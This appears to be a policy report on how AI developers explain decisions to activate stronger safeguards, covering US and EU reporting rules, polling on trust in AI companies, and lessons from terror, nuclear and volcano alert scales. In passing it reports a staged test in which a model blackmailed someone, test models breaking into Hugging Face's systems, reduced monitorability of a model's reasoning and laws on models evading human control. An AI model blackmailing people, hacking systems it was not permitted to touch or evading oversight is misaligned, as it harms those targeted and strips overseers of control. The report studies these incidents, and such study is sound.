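According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The duties have applied since August 2025. According to a news story on Rep. Lieu's website, the EU gained powers in August 2026 to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers.

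The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies can choose whether to sign the Code. CSET writes that regulators will assume a company that follows it is complying with the act. The Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so a signatory could still be found at fault.

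Under the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the Code's text, signatories define risk tiers by what a model can do, and may also take into account how it tends to behave. For each tier, they describe in advance the safeguards they would need. They must send a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, by the time they put the model on the market. (In some cases they can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 working days late.)

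That report must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, what would change that conclusion, how the company decided to proceed, and which safeguards it is using. Companies can't redact anything unless national security law requires it. The AI Office should therefore be able to work out why a company activated a safeguard, but the public might not, because signatories only have to publish a summary if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

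Serious incidents have shorter deadlines, which start when the company learns that its model was involved. The company has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face fits the 5-day category much better than it fits any of California's definitions.

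The EU incident report must also describe what the company has done in response. In a case like OpenAI's in the summer of 2026, that description would help officials separate the measures that followed the intrusion from those that followed the Astra finding. The basic report in California and New York doesn't include one.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has relied on voluntary agreements. On 29 September 2026, it announced an executive order and an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

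The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials met the six companies in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. None of these deadlines had passed in early December.

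An auditor with access to internal records could check a company's stated reason for a safeguard, which outsiders could not do for Opus 4. The public would benefit only if the auditor's findings became public.

Federal officials may also learn of a dangerous capability before the public does. Newsday (2026) reports that an executive order in June set up voluntary government vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. In September, a coalition letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the president to publish the still-confidential framework for these reviews.

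### What developers have to report

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Must a developer report an activation? | Must it give the reason? | Do incidents have a separate route? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not as such; steps required by its framework go in the launch report | Not directly, but it must summarise test results and must not mislead | Yes, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
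| RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Same as SB 53, though the state could add rules | Same as SB 53 | Yes, within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk |
| EU AI Act, for companies following the Code | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | Yes, to the AI Office, usually by the time of release | Yes, as part of explaining why the risk is acceptable | Yes, within two to 15 days |
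| White House Accord | Voluntary, with deadlines from 31 December 2026 | Not among its reported main commitments | Not among its reported main commitments | None among its reported main commitments |

### Why Fortune called the same framework binding and voluntary

In February 2026, when California's SB 53 was in force, Nolan wrote in Fortune that OpenAI's safety commitments were "now legally binding under California law". In July, with the law still in force, she called the company's Preparedness Framework "a voluntary commitment by OpenAI, rather than a legal requirement".

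The February description is right about the consequences, since the attorney general can seek a fine if OpenAI fails to follow its published framework, but it might lead readers to think that California wrote the commitments. The July description correctly describes the origin of the commitments, because no law required OpenAI to define a Critical level or promise to halt development there. That article also says that the EU requires companies to adopt such a policy but leaves out SB 53, so a reader could conclude that OpenAI was legally free to break its promises in the United States.

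Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which had accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, told Nolan that SB 53 basically requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and not violate it. His description, which fits both articles, means that OpenAI chose its commitments and must keep them under California law until it changes them.

OpenAI also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, so anyone who wants to call a broken promise illegal should first check whether the document containing the promise is OpenAI's framework for the purposes of SB 53.

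### How officials have used these events

Officials have cited the Hugging Face intrusion in at least two places, including an August letter to OpenAI from Iowa's attorney general and other states. In July, after the intrusion, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow down or suspend their models.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called for Congress to pass the bill in 2026 because advanced models were already carrying out "unauthorized hacks of other companies". He was right to cite incidents as the reason. He gave the interview on 6 August, the day before OpenAI announced its restrictions on Astra, so that announcement could not have prompted the bill, although the news story on his website covers both.

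The letter and Lieu's remarks don't contain the mistake that reporters made about Opus 4. But neither cited an activation of safeguards, and two examples are too few to show that officials rarely make that mistake.

The power to shut models down fits the danger Lieu described, but it might not have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI could already stop its tests, but did so only about a week after the break-in, once it noticed what the models were doing. A law based on this incident would therefore need to cover monitoring as well as shutdowns.

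### Whether the rules could aim at the wrong danger

California's lawmakers blurred the distinction between a new capability and an incident. In the findings at the start of SB 53, they wrote that incident reports would help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge", but a new capability is not an incident under the law's definition. When OpenAI found that Astra might be able to attack well-defended systems by itself, nobody had suffered harm and the model had not deceived anyone, so OpenAI had no incident to report.

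The confidential summaries of internal risk could have covered Astra, but they are due only every three months, so the state might not have received the relevant one until early November. OpenAI released the model on 3 September. New York's RAISE Act contains nearly the same sentence about incident reports.

A lawmaker who believed that blackmail had triggered ASL-3 could make a more serious mistake by requiring companies to tell the government whenever they activate such safeguards, expecting early warning of deceptive models. Companies would then report a well-behaved model that knew a lot about biology but not a deceptive one that knew little. Astra, for example, received a higher rating than GPT-5.6 Sol despite behaving better in tests.

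The existing rules mostly avoid this mistake. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons, serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade human control. The listed crimes include extortion, although the blackmail in Anthropic's test was far below the scale the law requires. Companies must also explain how they manage the risk that a model they use internally will get around oversight. The EU's Code requires signatories to test how models tend to behave as well as what they can do, but lets them decide whether behaviour counts towards a risk tier.

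Rules could also discourage precautions. If officials treated every activation of safeguards as proof of danger, as one entry in the OECD's incident monitor did with OpenAI's slowdown, companies would have a reason to conclude they could rule the danger out. The EU's Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Lawmakers who want companies to report activations should consider saying the same about reporting an activation.

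There is a good case that striking findings can justify new rules, regardless of what triggered the safeguards. Companies choose their own thresholds and can leave out serious dangers, as Anthropic did with cyberattacks. Lawmakers shouldn't have to wait for a company to activate safeguards before they respond to a model that blackmails people in tests or breaks into another company's systems.

This argument is convincing about whether to legislate, but it doesn't settle what the law should require. Evidence of blackmail in a staged test supports rules on testing models and disclosing how they behave. The Hugging Face intrusion supports rules on isolating and monitoring models during tests. Evidence that a model could help amateurs make biological weapons supports requiring filters and better protection of the model's weights.

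## Estimating the effect on public belief and trust

Nobody appears to have studied how the public understands a developer's decision to activate stronger safeguards. Researchers could do so cheaply by showing one group an accurate report on Claude Opus 4 and another group a report that gives the blackmail as the reason for the safeguards, then asking both a week later why Anthropic acted. Until someone does this, any claim that misreadings have damaged trust in AI companies or raised fear of their models is a guess.

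There is little research on the wider subject either. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) says that researchers have neglected how people's perception of AI risk relates to their trust in the industry. Pollsters have since asked many questions about trust in AI companies, but nearly always in general terms. An estimate therefore has to combine those polls with experiments on other kinds of news and warnings.

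### Misleading headlines on accurate articles

In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) gave students articles with accurate text and varied whether the headline matched the main point or emphasized a minor one. One news article reported that burglaries had risen by 0.2% in a year but fallen by 10% over a decade. An opinion article presented expert evidence that genetically modified food is safe, but its misleading headline warned of health risks.

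A misleading headline on the news articles made people remember the details less well, though they still drew mostly sound conclusions. On the opinion articles, it distorted their conclusions. For example, people expected more harm to public health than the evidence in the article supported.

A story about why a company added safeguards is part news and part interpretation, so either result could apply. The Next Web's story on Claude Mythos Preview was structured much like the articles the students read, with the escape in the headline and Anthropic's actual reason in the second paragraph. The experiment may understate the effect of such a story, because the students read the whole article, while many people online see only the headline. It may also overstate the effect, because people who follow the news see several reports, and most reports on OpenAI's first restrictions on Astra gave the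 right cause.

### Why a wrong cause survives its correction

People often keep using information after learning that it was false, which psychologists call the continued-influence effect. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, had people read short messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one reported that the closet had been empty. Many readers still brought up the paint and gas when explaining the fire, even though they remembered the correction. They mentioned them much less often when the correction also supplied another cause, such as evidence of arson.

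*Misinformation and Its Correction*, a review (Lewandowsky, Ecker et al., 2012), concluded that a retraction at best halves the number of times people refer to the false information, though these experiments count every mention of a discredited detail and so pick up even small effects. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrected misinformation left an average effect of r = −0.05. Squaring that correlation suggests the misinformation would account for about 0.25% of the variation in people's answers.

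Corrections worked less well than average when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had encountered it several times, or when the correction came late. They worked better when they came from whoever had made the claim.

Most of those conditions were unfavourable for Claude Opus 4, since several established outlets made the mistake and didn't correct it. But they also printed the true cause, so their readers had less left to explain than the people who learned only that a closet was empty.

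Some readers probably still believe the blackmail led to ASL-3. The experiments measured what people infer about a single event, so they give no reason to expect a large effect on what readers think of AI companies.

### False alarms and the boy who cried wolf

Some precautionary activations will turn out to have been unnecessary. In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, people stop listening after enough false alarms. Jones (2026) argues in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for a campaign group, that because of repeated alarms from AI companies, citizens "no longer know what to believe". Jones offers no data, but researchers have tested the fable's claim on tornado warnings, about three quarters of which are false alarms in the United States.

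Studies conflict on whether false alarms weaken people's response to later warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They found that when an area's false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado could be expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states and found that a county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter. People who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

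In the laboratory study *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes wrong. They made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high or very low, but lowering the rate slightly did not significantly change how often they followed the advice.

False alarms can make people take warnings less seriously, but a few don't necessarily do so, and people are poor at noticing how many there have been. The effect may be even weaker for AI safeguards. People who shelter from a tornado soon learn whether it came, but the public almost never learns whether a model was in fact dangerous when its developer "could not rule out" that it was, so most unnecessary activations never become visible false alarms. Ordinary people also don't have to do anything when a developer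 activates safeguards. If warning fatigue matters here, it will matter most among the officials, customers and reporters who have to decide how seriously to take the next announcement.

There is a little evidence on warnings about AI itself. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a tool that alerts people to risks while they use a chatbot. Participants examined individual answers more critically, but their overall trust in chatbots stayed largely the same. The essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Stories about AI as a threat to human existence increased participants' concern about catastrophe without reducing their concern about more immediate harms. Neither study involved a company announcing a precaution, but both suggest that a warning can change one belief without changing related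 ones.

### How far Americans trust AI companies

Trust was low however pollsters asked about it. The table below draws on Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). It also includes two surveys from organisations with a stake in the answers: *AI Toplines* (2026) from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, and a YouGov survey for Anthropic (2026).

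| Survey | People asked | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51,993 people aged 16 and over, November–December 2025 | Trust in AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used | 15% trust them; 43% trust independent experts |
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 adults, February 2026 | Confidence in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly" | 8% a great deal or quite a bit; 25% some; 59% not too much or none |
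| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | Whether companies should set and check their own safety standards, or the federal government should | 24% companies; 62% government |
| Verasight | 1,690 adults, June 2026 | Whom they trust more to determine whether a model is safe | 14% Anthropic; 30% the US government; 56% not familiar enough to say |
| Gallup | Adults, 2026 | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% a lot or some |
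| Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults, September 2026 | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 24% a lot or some; 74% not so much or none |

These figures are not comparable. Gallup asked about businesses in general, most of which use AI but do not develop it. Pew offered "some" as a middle answer, and a third of Americans have confidence in the companies if that answer counts as trust, but fewer than a tenth do if it does not. None of the questions mentions safeguards, thresholds or precautions. The Reuters/Ipsos poll covered by International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) came closer to the subject in September, when nearly three in four Americans said technology companies were not doing enough to prevent harm.

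The trends are more informative than the levels. In Pew's survey, 59% had little or no confidence in the companies in both August 2024 and February 2026. Between those dates, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time and OpenAI began treating its models as High in biology and then in cybersecurity. Any effect of those announcements, or of the mistakes about them, on public confidence was either too small to show or cancelled out by something else.

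Gallup found that the share of Americans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in May 2025, then fell to 27% by 2026. The decline was steepest among adults under 30, whose trust fell from 30% to 20%. The 2025 interviews ended ten days before Anthropic released Opus 4, so the decline coincides with the period of the safeguard activations. But it also coincides with growing worry about jobs, and nothing connects it to safeguards in particular.

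Individual news stories probably matter less to trust than people in the industry assume. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), an analysis of Reddit discussions, found that people who gave a reason for trusting or distrusting AI mostly cited their own experience, ahead of media reports and AI companies. Dario Amodei, quoted in Willison (2026), denies that warnings by AI leaders are the main cause of the public's negative view. He blames decades-old distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry. Amodei has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the flat trend in Pew's surveys is consistent with it.

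The most useful number in the table may be Verasight's 56%, the share of people who said they did not know enough about the situation to choose between Anthropic and the government on the safety of a model. People who have never heard of a decision cannot misread the reasons for it, so misreadings of safeguard activations are probably concentrated in the minority who follow AI news. That minority includes most of the people who write laws, buy AI systems and report on them.

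All of this evidence is American. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) finds that distrust of AI is concentrated almost entirely in the English-speaking developed world, while trust in ChatGPT and Gemini rose in nearly every market it tracked. A misleading headline may well affect readers differently in Lagos or Tokyo, but nobody has measured that either.

### Taking an activation as proof that a model is out of control

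Reporters who linked ASL-3 to blackmail invited readers to think that Anthropic had lost control of the model and was containing it. A few people already suspect something similar of the whole industry. In Slingshot Strategies' open-ended poll, *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words*, several respondents said without prompting that even the people building AI do not seem to feel in control.

Campaigners also find escape stories useful. The consultancy Engagious (2026) played messages about AI risk to focus groups of liberal and conservative men and women, who registered their reactions on dials. The argument for safety rules that worked with all the groups starts with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, then moves to the Hugging Face intrusion, and then to catastrophes that might come later. The groups were small and Engagious was looking for persuasive messages, so the results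 do not show what most people believe. They do suggest why people keep repeating the story of the intrusion but not a finding that a company "cannot rule out" something.

But polls show that people can picture AI dangers other than a machine that rebels. In September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves. In Anthropic's survey, criminal use, surveillance and terrorism each worried more people than AI "going rogue". The danger behind ASL-3 was an amateur with a biological weapon, which is the kind of harm the larger group in the Quinnipiac poll already fears. Anyone who hears the true explanation should therefore find it easy enough to believe.

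### Taking an activation as marketing

People who distrust the companies are more likely to make the opposite mistake and assume that a company warning of danger is just boasting about its model. When Verasight asked adults about the regulations that AI companies have proposed for their own industry, 43% thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Proposing a law is different from restricting a model, but people who doubt the companies' motives for one will probably doubt their motives for the other.

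This reading goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI introduced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, and withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* says some researchers considered this a wise precaution while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. It also repeats the popular claim that OpenAI declared the model "too dangerous to release". OpenAI's announcement in fact cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure, so even in 2019 people were retelling a precaution as a firm judgment that the model was too dangerous.

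OpenAI began releasing larger versions in stages that May and published the full model in November. The feared harms did not occur, which The Decoder attributes partly to the alternatives that had appeared by then. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that the staged release had helped much, because others could easily replicate the work, but thought it might set a useful precedent.

GPT-2 is the field's closest example of a visible false alarm. The harm OpenAI feared did not follow even after the full release, which is evidence that the company misjudged the danger. This is only weak evidence about the company's sincerity, since people who are honestly worried also overestimate risks.

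Seven years later, Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview from the public drew the same suspicion. "They're scared of it. They're selling it anyway," runs the introduction to the column *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* (2026). By the autumn, critics were applying the argument to the industry's warnings in general:

- Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are presenting their own work as supremely important and worth unprecedented investment.
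- Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, contends that stories about "rogue" agents "escaping" generate press and impress investors.
- Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the narrower point that a warning about the technology can also advertise its power.

These essays are mostly about predictions that AI will wipe out humanity. Someone can make such a prediction without naming a threshold, reporting a test or restricting a product. Even if the critics are right about those predictions, they still need a separate argument about a decision like the one on Mythos Preview.

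That case has some strength. Anthropic's policy did not require the restriction, so the company chose both to impose it and how to explain it. A model that only selected organisations may use sounds formidable. The partners were also potential customers. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Limiting access was therefore compatible with selling the model to some of the richest companies in the world. Sam Altman's remark that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits 'high'" can also be read as a boast about a product.

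The evidence on the other side is stronger than it was for GPT-2. Mythos Preview had found and exploited real flaws in widely used software, and people outside the company had noticed the trend as well. In The Decoder's account, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of Linux, said that AI-generated security reports had changed within about a month from obvious rubbish to something worth taking seriously. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was spending hours a day on them. (Both were describing AI tools in general, so they support Anthropic's account of the danger more than its claims for this model.)

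Safeguards also cost money, which a company seeking only publicity would avoid spending. Anthropic's filters on Claude Fable 5 spoiled its performance on graduate-level science questions, and OpenAI delayed Astra while it improved its security. Investors, who have the most to gain from good marketing, don't all think warnings are good marketing. Some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to tone down his talk of doom, according to a report in The Information cited by Axios, though another investor told Axios that the company's warnings were credible. In *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) treats Amodei's habit of telling people that AI has a safety problem as a problem in itself.

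The developer and commentator Simon Willison, quoted in The Decoder, was probably right to call "too dangerous to release" a great way to "build buzz around a new model" and still expect that the caution was warranted in this case. Because a company can profit from a true statement, its commercial interest is a good reason to examine the tests and what the company gave up, rather than skip them.

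### How misreadings could discourage disclosure

Both misreadings leave a developer with little reason to explain why it activated stronger safeguards. If people take an activation as proof that the model is out of control, a company that announces one looks worse than a rival that kept quiet or never ran the tests. If people take it as marketing, the company gets no credit for the precaution. No data show that a developer has withheld an announcement for either reason, so this is only an argument about incentives.

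As an invented example of how belief could affect trust, suppose that a reader who understands why the company activated stronger safeguards gives it one point of goodwill, a reader who thinks the model is out of control takes away two, and a reader who suspects marketing neither adds nor removes any.

- **60 readers in 100 understand, 20 see a model out of control and 20 see marketing:** 60 − 40 = 20 points gained.
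- **30 understand, 20 see a model out of control and 50 see marketing:** 30 − 40 = 10 points lost.

The number of frightened readers is the same in both cases. The extra sceptics do not harm the company directly, but they replace people who would have given it credit, and losing that credit is enough to make silence the better choice.

The critics may be right about the companies, which would weaken the argument. If sounding dangerous attracts customers and investors, developers have a reason to announce too much and exaggerate, and public scepticism would be a useful check. Restraint might also earn more goodwill than the example allows. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports that a large majority of AI users support slowing AI development and say that it would help build trust in the models. But these users are predicting their own reactions, and they may react differently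 to an actual headline.

Developers have so far kept making announcements. Anthropic continued to publish long system cards after the blackmail headlines, and OpenAI promptly explained its restrictions on Astra. These cases can't show whether companies have kept other activations quiet, because outsiders see only the ones that companies disclose.

Any such discouragement would probably show first in what companies publish voluntarily. California already requires some disclosure, and 89% of adults in Verasight's survey supported making companies disclose their safety-test results. But developers still decide whether to build an elaborate scenario in which their model might blackmail someone. Anthropic made headlines by publishing the result of one such test, but a company that had never run it would have had nothing to report.

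## Writing an announcement that readers can understand

Many reporters and most readers will never open the system card, so a developer's best chance to prevent a misreading is the first few sentences of its announcement. Those sentences should answer the questions a careful outsider would otherwise have to research.

### What the opening should contain

The opening should cover eight points, in roughly this order.

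| Point | What the writer needs to find out first |
|---|---|
| The danger | Which threat the decision-makers had in mind, in words that someone outside the field would use |
| How certain the developer is | Whether it found that the model has the ability or could not rule it out |
| Required or chosen | Which clause of the framework applied, in the version in force that day |
| What the safeguards do | Whom or what each measure stops |
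| What they leave alone | Which dangers remain, and which harmless uses the measures may block |
| Findings that played no part | Which alarming test results or recent incidents readers might take for the reason |
| Who decided | Who had the final say, and who advised them |
| Review | The date of the next review, and what result would change the decision |

The writer should get the answers from the people who made the decision, or from their written record. The writer can ask them which finding would have changed their decision if it had come out differently. If two findings were each enough to justify the decision, a different result for just one of them would not have changed it, so the writer should also ask whether each finding was enough on its own. When a capability and an incident both contributed, the notice should give the reason for each measure separately.

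Anthropic covered most of these points in its notice on Claude Opus 4, though it left out the blackmail test. OpenAI did much the same for Astra, and used one sentence to rule out a link with the Hugging Face intrusion. Neither company set a review date or named the person who made the decision.

### Colour-coded terror alerts

Governments have long used levels to warn people about uncertain dangers. In March 2002, the United States introduced a five-colour scale for the risk of terrorism. Each colour indicated how likely and grave an attack might be, but usually not where or when. *Homeland Security* (2004), testimony from GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, reports that officials admitted they had no explicit criteria for changing the level. The level had stayed at yellow except for five periods at orange.

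People had little reason to act on a colour. The Taipei Times (2003) reported congressional researchers' warning that the public might do nothing when the level rose. Shapiro and Cohen (2007), in *Color Bind*, add that people increasingly saw the system as politically manipulated and that it had no built-in way to recover their confidence. A task force found indifference at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst, according to Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system* (2009).

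The colours worked better for institutions. According to the task force's findings, which Security Debrief reproduced, the system helped police forces, fire departments and companies plan what to do at each level. A label is useful to people who have a plan attached to it. Newspaper readers may not know what "ASL-3" means, even if Anthropic's security staff do.

Officials gradually made the alerts more specific. A follow-up GAO report, also titled *Homeland Security* (2004), lists the changes that the Department of Homeland Security made in response to GAO's recommendations. In August 2004, for example, the department raised the level only for financial services in New York City, northern New Jersey and Washington. Its 2007 procedures called for each announcement to include the reason for the change.

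The task force also noticed that the level rose more easily than it fell. It proposed that the level return to normal automatically within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified a longer alert, and that the public then be told what had happened to the threat. Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano told the Los Angeles Times (2011) that the colours had "faded in utility", and the department replaced them that year. Alerts under the new system carry an expected expiry date, according to Sacramento County's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)*, and officials announce any extension or cancellation in the same way as the original alert.

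The replacement may have overcorrected. Four years later, *The Problem of Warning* (Grossman, 2015) described it as "silent since its inception". A developer that waited for specific, confirmed evidence before making an announcement could also end up announcing nothing.

AI safeguards need a review date, but they should not expire automatically. Unlike a terrorist plot, which may pass, a model keeps its abilities for as long as people can use it. When a developer lifts a precaution, it should explain what it learned. GAO cites experts who argued that people lose faith in warnings mainly when nobody explains the false alarms, however many there are.

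### The scale for nuclear events

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) uses seven levels to show the public how significant an event was for safety. After the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi power plant, the national regulator first rated three of the plant's reactors separately at Level 5. On 12 April, it raised the rating to Level 7, the highest. Physics Today's *Japan raises nuclear crisis level to 7* (2011) attributes the change to new data on the radiation already released, not to any change at the plant. NucNet, a nuclear news agency, reported that the regulator had also begun to rate the three reactors together as a single event.

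Anyone who saw only the numbers could have thought that the accident had suddenly become much worse, or that it was as bad as the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, the only other event at Level 7. Fukushima had in fact released about a tenth as much radioactive material as Chernobyl. In *INES ‘Did Not Play Its Part’ In Fukushima-Daiichi Communications*, Dalton (2012) reported from a conference on crisis communication that the scale "did not play its part as a communications tool".

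The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) responded with new guidance, IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014). It includes draft answers to questions from the public, such as whether Level 7 means a high chance of deaths from cancer. The answer is no, because the two highest levels depend only on how much material escapes. (The question is understandable. Physics Today had explained Level 7 as a release "with widespread health and environmental effects".)

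Several of the IAEA's other suggestions suit AI developers:

- **Give the range.** While the facts are unclear, officials can say that an event is "at least Level 3" and that the rating is provisional.
- **Explain a revision.** They should say whether the accident changed, new information arrived or someone refined an estimate. A developer that moves from "cannot rule out" to "has reached" should likewise say whether the model changed or only the evidence did.
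- **Show the whole scale.** "Level 3" means more to someone who knows that there are seven levels.
- **Don't use ratings as a scorecard.** The more an organisation's reputation depends on low ratings, the more pressure its staff face to give them.

The IAEA tells officials not to base emergency measures on an event's rating on the nuclear scale, so they can protect people while they are still arguing about the rating. In AI frameworks, by contrast, the threshold triggers the safeguards, so people who are confused about the level can easily misunderstand why the developer acted.

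### Volcano alert levels

The US Geological Survey (USGS) ranks volcanoes on four alert levels, from Normal to Warning. Its *Volcano Alert Levels* explains that the levels are for people on the ground, while pilots use a matching set of colours for ash in the air. The third level, Watch (orange), can mean that an eruption may be on its way or that one is already happening without posing much danger.

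*Volcano alert level systems* (Fearnley and Beaven, 2018) describes a pilot who regularly flew in Alaska, where orange meant unrest and a growing chance of an eruption with ash. On a flight to Hawaii, he saw that the Kilauea volcano was at orange and expected a diversion or at least a warning. He heard nothing and landed normally. Kilauea was erupting with so little ash that the authorities had restricted only low flights close to it. Orange was correct in both places because it covers both situations, but the pilot had learned only the meaning used in Alaska.

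OpenAI's "High" has the same flaw, since it covers both confirmed and merely possible abilities.

Fearnley and Beaven base their study on 93 interviews with volcano scientists and the people who use their alerts. The scientists meant an alert level to describe the state of the volcano, while users took it as a measure of how urgently they needed to pay attention. One scientist complained that a single level squeezes "a ten-dimensional problem down to one dimension". Some interviewees worried that people would become complacent in places like Hawaii, where a volcano could stay at orange for years.

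The USGS had already standardised its levels in 2006, replacing the systems that individual observatories had developed. The labels became consistent, but orange still had two meanings. Fearnley and Beaven advise against further standardisation and recommend more conversation between scientists and users. When a level changes, observatory staff first telephone the main agencies, who can ask questions, and then send the written notice. A developer could do the same with government testing institutes, large customers and reporters who cover the field.

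The written notice can also rule out the most likely misreading. When the USGS raised Mauna Loa's alert level from Normal to Advisory in 2015, it explained that the volcano was showing persistent low-level unrest, but that this did not mean "that an eruption is imminent or certain" (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *The art (and science) of assigning volcano alerts levels*, 2015).

### Numbered levels or plain descriptions

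Readers who are given a probability may not know whether it is high. In focus groups for *Absolute risk representation in cardiovascular disease prevention*, most patients assumed that a 16% risk was safe because it was far below 75% or 80%. They became concerned only when they learned that doctors consider 16% high. If a developer announced a 10% chance that its model was over a threshold, readers would probably assume that was safe too, even if 10% was ample reason to act.

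Colours need explaining too. In interviews for *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, two of the six people who saw a traffic-light scale said without prompting that green might make people careless. The 2009 task force on terror alerts split evenly on whether to keep colours.

An announcement works better when it describes the danger before giving the label. The label still belongs in the announcement because outsiders need it to look up the rule. OpenAI did this fairly well in September 2026, when it announced that Astra met its Critical threshold and used the next sentence to explain in ordinary words what the model could do.

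### One document or separate ones

That September overview had a different weakness. Its seven points about Astra covered hacking ability, resistance to jailbreaks, conduct and how well OpenAI could monitor the model's reasoning. Someone who skimmed them might conclude that the fifth point, the decline in monitorability, had helped put the model at Critical.

Separate documents avoid this confusion, but they let a company publicise a flattering decision while burying an embarrassing result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard that gives developers credit only for information in the model report itself, so that outsiders have all the evidence in one place and don't miss anything important.

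A developer can meet both needs with a short notice about the decision and one full report with separate chapters on capability and behaviour. The notice should link to both chapters. It should mention a behavioural finding only if the finding contributed to the decision or readers are likely to think it did.

### Naming an unrelated finding

A company that writes "this has nothing to do with blackmail" will tell some readers about the blackmail for the first time, and the denial may make them suspicious. But if the company says nothing, reporters who come across the finding elsewhere will have to guess how it relates to the safeguards.

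Whether the notice should name a finding that played no part in the decision depends on whether readers will hear about it anyway. If the company is publishing the finding that day, or it is already in the news, the notice should name it. An obscure result can stay in the system card. If the notice names the finding, it should give the true reason for the safeguards first, and it should also say what the company is doing about the problem the finding revealed. Otherwise, readers may take "this played no part" to mean that the company doesn't care about that problem.

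### A common scale across companies

Readers would find notices easier to compare if every company used the same thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes common minimum thresholds and a shared way of measuring them, while leaving companies free to set stricter ones. For misuse, it proposes measuring expected harm, which is the number of attempts per year multiplied by the chance of success and the harm from each success.

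Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals attempt a certain kind of attack 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected annual harm is 1,000 × 0.02 × $5 million = $100 million. If a publicly available model raises the success rate to 3%, it adds $50 million, for a total of $150 million. If the developer restricts the model to vetted users, and a tenth as many attempts use it as a result, it adds $5 million. A common scale would therefore have to specify who can use the model as well as what it can do.

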